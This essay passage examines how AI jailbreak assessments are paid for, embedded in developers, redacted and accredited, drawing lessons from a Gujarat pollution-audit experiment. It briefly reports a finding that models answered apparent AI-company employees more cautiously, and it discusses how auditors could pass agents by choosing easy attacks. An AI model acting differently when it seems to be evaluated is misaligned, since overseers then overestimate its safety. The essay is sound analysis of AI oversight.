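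An insurer can also profit from insuring a weak safeguard if it charges enough. If the bank pays a premium of €200,000 a year and there is a 2 per cent chance of a €3 million claim, the expected payout is €60,000, so the insurer would be willing to sell the policy even if it knew about the weakness. Insurance gives AIUC a good reason to measure the risk accurately, but a weaker reason to refuse the certificate or tell customers what it found.

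AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. It also warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed a family of jailbreaks, they could miss it in every agent the company certifies.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement.

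Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the first group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the second group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

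Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

Jailbreak tests are also harder to check than emissions measurements. If a pollution auditor reports a false number, a second measurement can expose the lie. A jailbreak auditor who wants to please the bank can do so without lying, by choosing easy attacks. Repeating the same 200 requests would give the same favorable result, so a second team would have to write its own attacks, with the same time and budget.

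A certifier could, however, look for results clustered just below the pass mark, as they were in Gujarat. If the pass mark were a 5 per cent failure rate and 40 of 50 reports gave rates between 4 and 5 per cent, the certifier should have some of those agents retested.

### Assessors inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a specified scope of work.

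This access could help with the main weakness of a first-level audit, because someone who works in the building can see whether staff follow the documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that having a million documents is no more useful to them than having none.

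But Chiodo also worries that assessors who have a desk and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the setup a recipe for "cultural capture". Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss.

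Anthropic and OpenAI both limit what their assessors can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Krywko reports that Amodei ruled out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, while Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

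Chiodo's position seems too strict for jailbreaks, since criminals could use the exact wording of a successful attack. A developer can withhold that wording and still report the number of attempts, the success rate and the kinds of attack that worked. If it withheld those too, readers would have to take the conclusion on trust.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concerns the pace of research rather than jailbreak resistance, but it shows how much a developer may want to withhold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could speed up other developers.

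An embedded assessor may also get different answers than a customer would. In August, Transluce reported that models adapted their behaviour to who the user appeared to be. They tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. An assessor who attacks a model from an employee's account might therefore overestimate its resistance.

### Who accredits the assessors

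The UK's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Buyers have no simple way to tell which of these companies are competent to test for jailbreaks. An outside body can accredit ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, but AIUC itself accredits the auditors who use its standard.

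The White House accord made the question of who assesses more urgent by calling for independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work.

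These are sensible proposals, but Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells such audits, as the article discloses. Schellman was also the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, and Desai praises the joint AICPA and AIUC offering as a promising step. Strict entry rules would tend to favour firms that are already accredited. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, openly acknowledges this interest, arguing that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, whom careless ones could otherwise undercut.

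Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for third-level audits. Given the evidence from Gujarat, this payment rule looks more promising than relying on disclosure. However, they have interests of their own, since two of them work for AIUC and others work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

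An accreditor would still need a way to recognise good work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remain notoriously difficult to construct. For jailbreaks, the accreditor could give each applicant the same agent, with weaknesses the accreditor already knows about, and count how many the applicant finds in a week. An accounting firm with excellent procedures might find none, while a small team of skilled attackers might find most but keep poor records.

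Desai accepts that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. The bank would probably do best to hire both kinds of assessor and let the attackers check the final report before the auditor signs it.
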